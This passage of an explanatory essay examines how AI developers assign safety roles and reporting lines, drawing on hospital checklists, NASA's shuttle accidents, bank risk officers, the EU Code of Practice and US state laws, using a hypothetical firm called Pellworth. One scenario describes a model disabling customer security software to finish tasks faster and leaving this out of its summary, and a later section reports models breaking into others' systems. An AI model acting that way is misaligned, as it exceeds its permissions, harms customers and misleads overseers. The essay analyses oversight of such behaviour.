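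In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape wrote that the most likely explanation was that many teams had not really used the list. The list helps patients only if the team does what the items call for, rather than just ticking the boxes. Local study teams had introduced the list to staff at the eight original hospitals and watched what happened.

That reading fits the adage, but other explanations are possible. Ontario's death rate was already less than half that of the eight hospitals, so it had less room to improve. The Ontario figures are also compatible with a reduction of up to about 20% in the odds of death. And the first study had no comparison hospitals, so some of its improvement may have had other causes, including the presence of researchers. The two studies show that the same document can accompany very different results in different places, and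 that the hospitals' own compliance reports didn't reveal this. They don't prove that people made the difference.

AI companies have the same problem with self-reported compliance. A company can report full compliance with its safety framework whether staff follow it carefully or just tick the boxes. The finding about responsibility probably applies to AI companies too, since people tend to neglect a task that everyone shares when they have other tasks with deadlines.

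The size of the effects does not carry over to AI developers. Researchers can count managers and deaths across hundreds of workplaces, but an AI developer makes far fewer releases than a hospital performs operations, each model differs from the last, and the accidents that matter most have not happened yet. Motives also differ. A surgeon wants the patient to live and gives up a few minutes for the checklist, whereas Pellworth's chief executive expected to lose sales by waiting.

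### What written rules do better

If Pellworth's head of safety resigned, the company would lose the person who counted an 11 as a 12, but it would still have the five-day rule. A successor could read the rule, and the risk committee could insist on it. Companies can rewrite their policies, but outsiders can compare the old and new versions, whereas they may not notice when an experienced tester leaves.

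Rules also protect a company from poor judgement, even by talented people, who may badly want to launch. A head of safety who has to argue that a score of 11 is close enough to 12 can lose to a more senior colleague. A policy that fixed the threshold at 10 would prevent that argument. Outsiders can also check a score against a threshold without knowing anyone at the company, but they would find it very hard to check a claim of "extensive experience".

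The strongest challenge to asking about people comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how employers responded to American civil rights law. Congress had banned discrimination without specifying how employers must comply. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) uses a survey of 346 organisations to trace how they created equal opportunity offices and anti-discrimination rules. Edelman argued that employers could set up these visible signs of compliance without changing much about whom they hired or promoted.

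*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined a sample of more than 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

Questions about titles and credentials could set off the same process at AI companies. But Edelman's work doesn't support relying on documents instead, because she counted written policies and grievance procedures among the symbols too. She also accepted that an office created for show can change an organisation if its staff come to believe in the job. That would help explain why Kalev and her colleagues found real gains from the same kind of office.

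The same question arose in a recent dispute at the chipmaker Nvidia, though over export controls rather than AI safety. In November 2026, under pressure from Congress over whether its chips were reaching China, the company announced a new post of chief compliance officer. John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, called the post "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive", according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Huang, raising governance concerns* (2026). He suspected that it might even give the chief executive more freedom by creating a "facade of monitoring". This was a prediction, since Nvidia had not yet hired anyone, and the job title alone could not show whether he was wrong.

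### When staffing is the better evidence

Information about staffing is more useful than a written policy when the policy leaves most decisions to judgement. A regulator who wants to know whether Pellworth's capability tests were thorough will learn more from finding out who ran them, how long the testers had and what they had tested before than from reading a sentence in the policy about rigorous testing. Staffing also matters more for dangers that nobody foresaw when the company wrote its policy, because the policy doesn't cover them and the company depends on someone noticing them.

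Information about staff is less useful where a rule is exact and someone outside the company can check the result. For example, records can show whether Pellworth gave its committee five days' notice, and the members' qualifications don't affect the answer. Staffing is also weak evidence when the regulator has only a list of titles, because a company can add a title quickly. The list goes out of date too, since the people who were there when the company answered may not be the ones reviewing the next model.

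The Justice Department's question about deals that a company stopped or changed avoids part of this problem because it is about what the staff achieved. A history of delayed launches is harder to invent than a job title. But a record with no objections is hard to interpret. If Pellworth's reviewers had not objected to any release in three years, the products might have been safe, the engineers might have fixed every problem before review, or the reviewers might have learned that objecting was bad for their careers. To tell these apart, a regulator would have to ask who decides on the reviewers' pay and promotion.

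## To whom should safety reviewers report?

At Pellworth, the head of research decides the head of safety's pay and promotion, and also needs the models to come out on time. Many companies in finance and aviation try to keep those two jobs apart, usually with the three lines model.

### The three lines

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how an AI company could adopt the model.

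The first line is the people who build and sell the product, and they also have to manage the risks it creates. In an AI company, this responsibility starts with whoever leads a research project or a product and goes up through middle managers to a single executive, such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting it between two executives, because each could then leave it to the other.

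The second line is the risk function. Its staff supply expertise that the first line lacks, such as knowledge of the law or of how to attack a safety filter. They also monitor how the first line manages risk and challenge it when they think it is doing badly. Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of both. Its staff might look for loopholes in a policy, or hire outsiders to attack a model and see whether the other two lines missed anything.

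| Line | Who sits in it | Reports to | Nearest equivalent at Pellworth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads, product managers and the executive above them | Chief executive | Heads of research and product |
| Second | Risk, legal and compliance teams, with a chief risk officer in charge of the risk process | Chief executive and the board's risk committee | Heads of safety and security, general counsel |
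| Third | Internal audit | The board, usually its audit committee | Nobody |

The second and third lines need a way to report to the board because outside directors work part-time and depend on information from the executives they oversee. Schuett writes that directors need an "independent ally" in the company. Without one, the chief executive controls both the launch and what the directors hear about it. Outside auditors can only partly make up for this, because they see the company at one point in time and may not get access to confidential information. Internal audit needs its own way to report to the board, separate from the risk officer's, in case the risk function has failed.

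It is less clear where a safety team belongs. Schuett thinks technical safety teams could do second-line work, but he also thinks they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management and that companies should probably give the job to someone else. He places lawyers in the first line if they are responsible for making the company comply, and in the second if they only advise. The same test works for safety staff. It puts Pellworth's head of safety in both lines, because that person decides whether a model has reached a threshold but only advises on its release.

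That kind of overlap is behind a common criticism of the model, which Schuett quotes: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Product engineers may leave a hole in a filter because they expect the testers to find it, and the testers may skip a check because they expect someone in audit to notice. Some critics have proposed a fourth or fifth line, which seems likely to make this worse. Schuett argues that the model can also solve this problem, because two teams that each assume the other is covering a risk will discover the gap when they have to write down who covers what. This works only if they do write it down, with one name for each task. Barrett and colleagues also want developers to document roles and lines of communication and make them clear to everyone in the organisation.

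In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces harm. He found some evidence for internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 audit heads at multinational companies in Germany. It suggested that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than other managers did, but it didn't show that fewer things went wrong.

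### One bad result on three organisation charts

Suppose Pellworth is six weeks from releasing its next model when a tester finds that, in 3 of 400 long tasks, the assistant switched off customer security software that was slowing it down and did not mention this in its summary of the work. Retraining the model would take a month. For now, this example leaves out the head of safety's direct route to the risk committee, to show the effect of the reporting line alone.

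Under the current reporting lines, the tester tells the head of safety, who tells the head of research the same afternoon. The head of research remembers that the team recently began rewarding the model for finishing quickly, and guesses the cause within an hour. No other arrangement would produce an explanation so fast. But the head of research also decides what to do about it. Three cases in 400 could be a quirk of the test, so running another round before alarming anyone sounds reasonable. The weekly note to the chief executive includes the accurate but vague phrase "some efficiency-related behaviours under investigation", and two weeks go by.

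If the head of safety instead reports directly to the chief executive, the chief executive hears about the security software in plain words the next morning. The head of research hears about it in a meeting, in front of colleagues, and objects that the test machines were unrealistically slow. The safety team no longer sees the training records routinely, so it needs ten days to answer the objection. The chief executive, who has no technical background, has to settle the dispute. The directors will learn of it only if the chief executive tells them.

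On the third chart, the head of safety reports to a chief risk officer, who reports to the chief executive and also meets the risk committee every month with no other executive in the room. The risk officer used to work at a bank and takes a few days to understand the result, then tells the chief executive and puts it on the committee's agenda. The directors ask about it with five weeks left before the launch, compared with five days in May, so there is still time to retrain. But researchers now know that any odd result may reach the board, and some become more careful about what they show the testers.

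### How a warning gets lost

Each additional manager in the reporting line makes a warning less likely to get through. Suppose each manager passes on a warning with a probability of 0.8. The chance that it gets past three managers is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

| The head of safety reports to | Who must pass the warning on before the board hears it | Chance that it arrives |
|---|---|---|
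| Head of research | Head of safety, head of research, chief executive | 51% |
| Chief executive | Head of safety, chief executive | 64% |
| Chief risk officer | Head of safety, chief risk officer | 64% |

The last two charts come out equal, but the calculation's biggest omission is that managers differ in how much they have to lose. If a chief executive with a launch date to protect passes bad news along half the time, and a risk officer 95% of the time, the second chart's figure falls to 40% and the third's rises to 76%.

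Giving testers a second route to the board can help as much as adding a new executive. If Pellworth kept its present chart but let testers write directly to the risk committee, and they did so only half the time, the board's chance of hearing their concerns would rise from 51% to 76%. This assumes that the two routes fail independently, which may not be true, because testers who have seen their boss get into trouble for speaking up will probably keep quiet too.

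The calculation also treats all warnings alike, although managers are more likely to pass on an alarming one and a stubborn tester can repeat a warning. Some filtering is useful, because a committee that heard every worry from every tester could not pick out the serious ones. Even a warning that reaches the committee may have no effect, as Pellworth found in May.

Finally, a warning can be much weaker by the time it reaches the people who decide. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, because a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces what happened to the engineers' doubts while the shuttle was in orbit. The engineers had estimated the damage with a tool meant for much smaller debris. They disclosed this at the bottom of a slide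 with six levels of text, under a title suggesting that the estimate erred on the side of caution. Their briefing took 40 minutes, but the managers in charge of the mission got a three-minute version, and worried e-mails from other engineers never reached them. The board wrote that information gets "rolled-up" as it rises through a hierarchy. The same thing happened to the security software in Pellworth's weekly note.

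### Pay, promotion and deadlines

The case for separate reviewers rests on their superior's power over their careers. When a head of safety who reports to the head of research delays a launch, the head of research misses a deadline and loses some standing with the chief executive, and perhaps a bonus. Reviewers can feel pressure even if the head of research threatens no one, because the head of safety knows who will write the next appraisal, and the testers know which of their colleagues got promoted.

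The Columbia board found that NASA's programmes bought safety services from the agency's field centres, so the programmes "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". A programme's budget affected how much safety work it could buy. At the Johnson Space Center, one division chief held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and had to give headquarters an independent assessment of his own activities.

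After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's chief and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up the office that July, but its head never got that authority, and safety staff around the agency still depended on the programmes for funding. Government auditors objected to this arrangement in 1990, and NASA had still not changed it when Columbia was lost. An AI company could easily repeat this mistake. If Pellworth moved its head of safety under the chief executive but the head of research still controlled the computers used for safety tests, the new reporting line would do little to make its reviews more independent.

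The board therefore recommended taking some decisions away from the shuttle programme. An independent Technical Engineering Authority would set technical standards and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. According to the text that Spaceflight Now published, it would also be the only body that could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly despite an unmet requirement. Headquarters would fund it directly, and NASA notes that the board wanted it to have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The programme had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 items it listed as ones whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said in a news report by Graham Warwick. Pellworth's closest equivalent to a waiver is a decision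 to launch while a known trick still gets past the safeguards.

Two accidents 17 years apart, with much the same diagnosis, are a serious argument against letting a programme pay for its own oversight, but they don't show how much the reporting lines contributed. The board also blamed shrinking budgets, schedule pressure and a habit of treating past success as proof of safety. It was working backwards from a disaster, and nobody investigated an accident-free agency with equally dependent safety staff in the same depth.

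### What happened at the banks

Banks offer a useful comparison because many went through the same crisis with different reporting lines. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compares how American banks organised risk management in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. It has details of reporting lines for 85 banks. The chief risk officer reported directly to the board at seven of them and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had neither arrangement.

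The average bank in this group lost 26% of its share value. After adjusting for size, capital and other features, Aebi and his colleagues found that returns were 24 to 33 percentage points higher where the risk officer reported to the board, and 28 to 37 points lower where the risk officer reported to the chief executive. Both differences are relative to banks with neither arrangement.

These differences are very large, but they rest on 13 banks, so two or three unusual banks could account for much of them. They are also only correlations, because the researchers had no valid way to test for cause and effect. A cautious bank might give its risk officer access to the board and also avoid bad mortgages, with neither choice causing the other. Reporting lines also don't easily explain why banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did worse than the 72 others, many of which probably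 had no chief risk officer. Aebi and his colleagues suggest that chief executives cared more about growth than risk. That would make such a risk officer useless, but it wouldn't explain why the bank did worse than one with no risk officer. Perhaps the banks taking the most risk were the most likely to create the post.

Their findings about boards suggest that access to directors is not enough. Banks with a risk committee did worse than banks without one unless the committee met often. The estimated break-even point was between six and seven meetings a year, but the average committee met about four times. Banks with more independent boards did no better, and in some calculations did worse. The researchers suspect that boards had pushed their banks to take risks that pleased shareholders at the time. Directors on a board like that would not welcome warnings from a risk officer who reports to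 them.

A larger study supports the general idea but measures something else. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, followed 72 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They scored each one on six points:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
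- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the risk committee had financial experience
- whether the committee met more often than average

The score mostly measures the risk officer's standing in the company and the board's attention to risk, and none of its points concerns who the officer reports to.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's risk by its average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which came to 4.7% for the average bank. A bank with a higher score one year tended to have smaller losses of this kind the next, even when they compared each bank only with itself over time. Banks that scored well before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Having a chief risk officer could not explain differences between banks by then, because the share of banks with one had risen from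 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008.

A strong risk officer may have restrained the traders, or a bank that became more cautious may have both cut its risks and promoted its risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli think that both happened and that the two are very difficult to tell apart, although their further tests suggest that the second explanation cannot account for the whole result. This is better evidence than the 13 banks provide, but it specifically supports giving a risk officer rank and pay.

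Either result may be weaker at AI companies. A bank's risk officer protects the bank's own money, so the directors have a selfish reason to listen, but much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on people outside the company.

### What reviewers lose by moving away

Testers who sit with the researchers see strange behaviour during training, weeks before the formal tests. They hear which shortcuts the team took, so they know which results to distrust. They can also influence the design. At Pellworth, a tester working with the team could have asked what the model might do to finish faster, before anyone rewarded it for speed. A reviewer who first sees the finished model can do little except ask for repairs or advise against the release.

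The Columbia investigation also supports this side of the argument. The board wrote that NASA's safety staff had to choose between rubber-stamping the programme's decisions and arguing in meetings where "the other side almost always has more information and analytic capability". A separate budget alone would not have fixed that. During the last flight, for example, a Houston team estimated the damage for the first time without guidance from the experienced Boeing engineers in California who had recently handed over the work. A risk assessment had warned that moving the work would increase the danger. The Houston team did not ask California for help, and the safety staff did not step in. To do so, the safety staff would have needed to know the tool used for the estimate well enough to see that it was the wrong one. Critics of the three lines model make the same complaint about banks, saying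 that risk staff often lacked the skill to challenge the people they were supposed to check.

Working closely with the teams they review can also make reviewers less independent. At the Kennedy Space Center, quality inspectors belonged to the divisions that prepared the shuttle for flight, and the Columbia board feared that they would become too "familiar" with the work to judge it. Similarly, a tester who helped to design a safeguard will find it harder to report that it doesn't work.

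The two sides are mostly arguing about different parts of the job. Early access and technical knowledge matter for running the tests. Pay and deadlines matter most when reviewers have to write down what the results mean and tell people who don't want to hear it. A company can organise these two parts of the job differently.

### What AI experts said in 2023

In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts whether they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Fifty-one responded, about half of them from AI companies. Three of the statements concerned the structures discussed here.

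| AI companies should have | Agreed | Disagreed | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A board risk committee | 81.1% | 5.4% | 37 |
| A chief risk officer | 78.9% | 2.6% | 38 |
| An internal audit team, independent of senior management and reporting directly to the board | 86.3% | 5.9% | 51 |

The experts agreed with nearly every statement, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Average agreement was 85.2%, slightly higher than for the risk committee or the risk officer. Agreement was 98% for five statements about testing and restricting models. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of their statements raised agreement throughout. About one in ten respondents answered "I don't know" when asked about a risk officer or a risk committee.

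Only the statement on internal audit specified a reporting line. People at AI companies supported it less strongly than academics did, with an average of 1.12 against 1.73 on a scale from −2 to 2, but they supported a board risk committee more strongly than any other group. None of the differences between groups on single statements was statistically significant.

Judging from public information, Schuett and colleagues thought that the AI companies had none of the three structures at the time. This was probably too harsh on the largest technology firms. Schuett's article from the previous year had noted that they seem to have internal auditors, although these auditors often neglect AI's risks to society. The survey is also not fully independent support for the three lines model, since Schuett had already recommended the model before leading the survey. He and his co-authors suggested that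 future surveys include people from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, who would know more about how these structures work in practice.

### Mixed designs

NASA compromised in its response to the Columbia board by placing the new technical authority in the office of its chief engineer, among people who understood the shuttle but did not report to the shuttle programme. A group that reviewed the response concluded that this met the intent of the board's recommendation, because the authority was free of the programme's budget and schedule pressures (assessment published by SpaceRef). The group was judging the new reporting structure, so its approval is weak evidence that flights became safer.

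An AI company could keep its testers among the researchers but have a risk officer hire them, set their pay and sign the risk report. The testers would then report to both the risk officer and the head of research. The head of research could still reward agreeable testers with interesting work, but could no longer block their promotions.

A company could also have two teams. One works with the researchers to make the model safer, and a smaller one, outside the research department, repeats the most important tests and writes the report. This costs more, and the second team needs its own computing budget and people good enough to catch the first team's mistakes. For catastrophic risks, Schuett thinks companies should accept some duplication rather than risk a gap in coverage.

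A company can also give reviewers more power without changing whom they report to. In 2002, a task force suggested that an independent safety body should hold one of three "keys" to a shuttle launch, so that it could stop any flight. The Columbia board thought this imperfect but agreed that such a body needs the authority to halt preparations. With a similar veto, Pellworth's safety team could have delayed the May launch regardless of who its boss was. But it would have had to overrule the person who sets its leader's pay, so a veto works better alongside a separate reporting line than in place of one.

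All these designs fail if one person ends up on both sides, as the division chief at Johnson did. This is especially likely in small companies, which have fewer people to choose from. Pellworth could not justify a whole audit department, but Schuett suggests that a smaller AI developer can start by making at least one person responsible for auditing.

Pellworth would probably do best to keep the testers where they are and appoint a risk officer who controls their pay, their computing budget and the risk report. The risk officer should have no part in research or sales, a separation that is also in the EU's Code of Practice. If the risk officer met the risk committee regularly without the chief executive, the directors would have more than five days to think. The board, not the chief executive, would also have to set the risk officer's pay, or the risk officer would have the same problem that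 the head of safety had.

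## Which roles do AI laws and codes require?

No law required Pellworth to set up a risk committee or specified where to place its head of safety in the organization. American states still leave such choices largely to companies. The EU has gone much further, but through a voluntary code.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly, harms large enough to affect society as a whole. The duty currently applies to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Act vague about what companies must do in practice. Article 55, which contains the duty, does not mention a committee, an executive or an auditor. The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Commitment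 8 of its safety chapter covers roles.

### The four responsibilities in the EU code

In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues divide the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. These responsibilities amount to the three lines model with the board above it. The table shows who holds each responsibility in the arrangement the Code treats as sufficient. The lighter rules apply to two EU categories of smaller company, which together cover firms with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover.

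| Responsibility | The work | Who holds it at a large company | Who may hold it at a smaller one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | One member of the supervisory board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Top executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product | The same |
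| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the risk owners, including by conducting risk assessments | At least one top executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development | At least one top executive |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether all this is adequate | Someone such as a head of internal audit, with an audit team and, where appropriate, outside auditors | The board, by assessing the arrangements periodically |

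The executives who own the risk have the strongest interest in releasing the model, but they can also change the training or hold back a feature. Owning the risk means they cannot treat safety as somebody else's job. Managers below them are each responsible for a single research area or product, so a large company may have several layers of risk owners.

The strictest condition is that the executive responsible for support and monitoring must not also be responsible for business activities that may create systemic risk, such as research and product development. Pellworth does not meet this condition. Its head of safety does the monitoring but is not a top executive, so the responsible executive is the head of research, whom the condition excludes. The chief executive could hardly take over the responsibility, since research and product both report to the chief executive. To comply, Pellworth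 would have to promote the head of safety or appoint a risk officer.

The condition keeps the monitoring executive out of research but doesn't specify whom that executive reports to or who sets their pay. A chief risk officer would satisfy it even if their bonus depended on a chief executive eager to launch. Only the person responsible for assurance has to report to the board or another independent body. None of the four roles has a veto, and Commitment 8 lets each company choose the approver.

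### Other arrangements remain possible

A company that meets all four conditions, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled this part of the Code. Other companies can still comply, because this part requires only that they define the four responsibilities clearly and spread them across the organisation in a way that suits its structure and complexity. Internal and external auditors, for example, are included only "if available".

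Suppose Pellworth left its head of safety under the head of research but set up a council of outside experts with its own testers and full access to the models. It could argue to the AI Office that the council does the monitoring, but it would have to back this up with records, because signatories must keep track of their key decisions and their reasons for relying on an unusual measure. If the presumption applied, Pellworth could mostly rely on its organisation chart instead.

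Published accounts disagree on whether following the Code also creates a presumption of compliance with the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes such a presumption. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the Act reserves this presumption for harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has formally adopted, and companies may only "rely on" the Code to demonstrate compliance. The second account fits the texts better. Samwald and colleagues themselves wrote that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

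The wording of Commitment 8 is unclear enough to need its own guide, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The guide focuses on the four responsibilities because they need the most clarification. It interprets them according to their ordinary meaning, the surrounding law and their purpose, and adds a checklist for companies.

These methods can give different answers. The Code requires a smaller company to have at least one top executive who supports and monitors risk management, but doesn't repeat the ban on that executive also running research. Taken literally, this would let Pellworth's head of research monitor the models they build. That would defeat the purpose of having a monitor, so the stricter interpretation seems better. A company with only three executives could fairly reply that it has nobody else, and proportionality,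 a general principle of EU law that the guide also considers, would support that argument.

### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 of the Code requires a company's management to oversee the allocation of resources to the people with these responsibilities: staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. NASA's safety staff had lacked money of their own and equal access to information. Computing power is a concern specific to AI, because testers need it to run the model.

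The Code requires resources that are "appropriate" for the systemic risks but sets no amounts. Before an accident, the AI Office would find it hard to prove that six testers were too few for a particular model.

Measure 8.3 of the Code requires companies to promote a healthy risk culture and lists signs of one. Leaders explain the safety framework to staff. Employees can challenge decisions, and say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns. The company acts on internal reports, and gives the staff who assess risk enough independence and suitable incentives to judge without bias. These are examples rather than separate duties, so a company could lack one without breaking the Code.

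One of the signs is that the company doesn't retaliate against people who give information about systemic risks to the authorities. That sign doesn't clearly cover an employee who objects only inside the company. If Pellworth's head of safety lost a bonus for writing to the risk committee, they would have to rely on the vaguer language about independence and incentives.

### Who signed, and what the public can see

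The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

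The list doesn't show which of the smaller signatories accepted Commitment 8. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the safety chapter that contains it is optional for companies that neither make nor plan a model with systemic risk. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act and must show in some other way that they comply.

Each signatory to the safety chapter must describe in its safety framework how it allocates the four responsibilities, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework. It has to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company whose public framework is vague may therefore have given the AI Office more detail.

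Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work corresponds to the Code. A phrase like Amazon's "senior leadership" wouldn't tell a reader who holds any of the four responsibilities. Companies that want a template can use the example framework that METR (2025) placed in the public domain, which draws on both the Code and California's law and has a section on risk responsibility. A template like this saves small companies work, but if many of them copy it, outsiders will learn little from the results.

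### The AI Office since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order a company to reduce a risk. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, put the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Omnibus, a later package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, but enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule.

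The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Makers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported dozens of recipients. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

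By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays this account from Euronews, also quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, as saying that the subjects of the requests included security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

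She did not mention roles or reporting lines, though questions about external evaluation are closely related to assurance. The requests may well cover more than her summary did. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, which would put testing before release outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, the AI Office would have trouble asking who let Pellworth's engineers use the new model in March. The AI Office does not seem to have penalised anyone over Commitment 8 yet.

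### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Pellworth would almost certainly be too small. These companies must publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes" and how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

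SB 53 does not require a risk officer, a board committee or a named approver. A company's framework must cover the use of outside assessors, but the law doesn't make the company hire an auditor. The law has one firm rule on escalation. Companies must give staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and must normally share the reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This would give Pellworth's testers a route to the board, which they don't have now.

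The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and breaking the company's own framework counts as a violation. A company that writes "the chief safety officer approves every release" can therefore face a penalty for skipping that approval, while one that writes "appropriate leaders review releases" has promised almost nothing the state could enforce. This gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to commit to less in them.

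California had considered stronger rules than those in SB 53. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance and to hire an outside auditor every year. An earlier draft of SB 53 also required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The original bill called for annual independent audits, but legislators dropped them. The version they passed in June 2025 required each large developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended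 act, which takes effect in January 2027, lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their internal governance.

Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. This gives the state an outside equivalent of the Code's assurance role. But auditors can check a company's conduct against its policy only where the policy is specific. For example, they could easily confirm that a named executive signed an approval, but would struggle to confirm that leadership gave a release due consideration.

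### NIST's voluntary framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Under the framework, organisations should document roles and lines of communication for managing AI risk, as Barrett and colleagues also advise. Staff and partners should receive training in AI risk management. Executive leaders should take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI systems.

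The framework also contains a milder form of the Code's separation. It calls for regular assessments that involve outside assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. Pellworth's testers might qualify because they did not build the model, even though their department did. The Code's separation depends instead on which executive is in charge.

NIST's framework is voluntary, but it can gain some legal force in California, where companies must describe how they incorporate national standards into their own frameworks. If a company adopted NIST's provisions on roles in its published framework, the state could hold the company to them.

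### Two older protected roles

The EU already had two laws that protect a particular job inside a company. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, such as those whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale. The officer advises on the law and checks whether the organisation follows it.

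Under Article 38, the employer may not instruct the officer on how to do this work, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and must have the necessary resources. The officer may hold another job in the company if it doesn't create a conflict of interest. The EU's Court of Justice explained in its 2023 *X-FAB Dresden* judgment that a conflict may exist if the other job involves deciding why and how the company processes personal data.

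The Belgian data protection authority enforced this rule in 2020, when it fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer was also head of compliance, risk management and audit. The authority reasoned that the heads of those departments decide how the departments handle personal data. The case suggests that an AI company combining several control jobs in one person should check whether that person would end up reviewing their own decisions.

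The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations (Article 41). Its head must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the management body and can warn it about risks. The company can't remove the head without the management body's approval, and must give regulators the head's name and contact details. The compliance officers need suitable qualifications and experience. Their duties include making sure that the company identifies and reports systemic risks, and organising its annual independent audit.

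Either law would have given Pellworth's head of safety more protection than the Code would. The head of research could not have punished a data protection officer for asking for two more weeks, or kept the head of a compliance function away from the board. But neither officer could have stopped the launch, because both laws leave that decision with management.

Data protection officers have legal protection, but they have not always had the resources they need. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, surveyed them in 2023 and found that some lacked the time, staff or training for the job, and that some lacked the reporting line to top management that the law requires.

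### The texts side by side

The table covers roles inside a company, so it leaves out the Illinois auditor. For the EU Code, it shows the conditions for a large company that wants the presumption.

| Text | Role | Independence | Qualification | Resources | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Commitment 8 | Four responsibilities, from board to audit | Monitoring executive may not run research or product development | None set in Commitment 8 | Appropriate staff, money, information and computing power | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, for breaching the AI Act |
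| California, SB 53 | The company describes its own governance | Left to the company | Left to the company | Left to the company | $1 million per violation |
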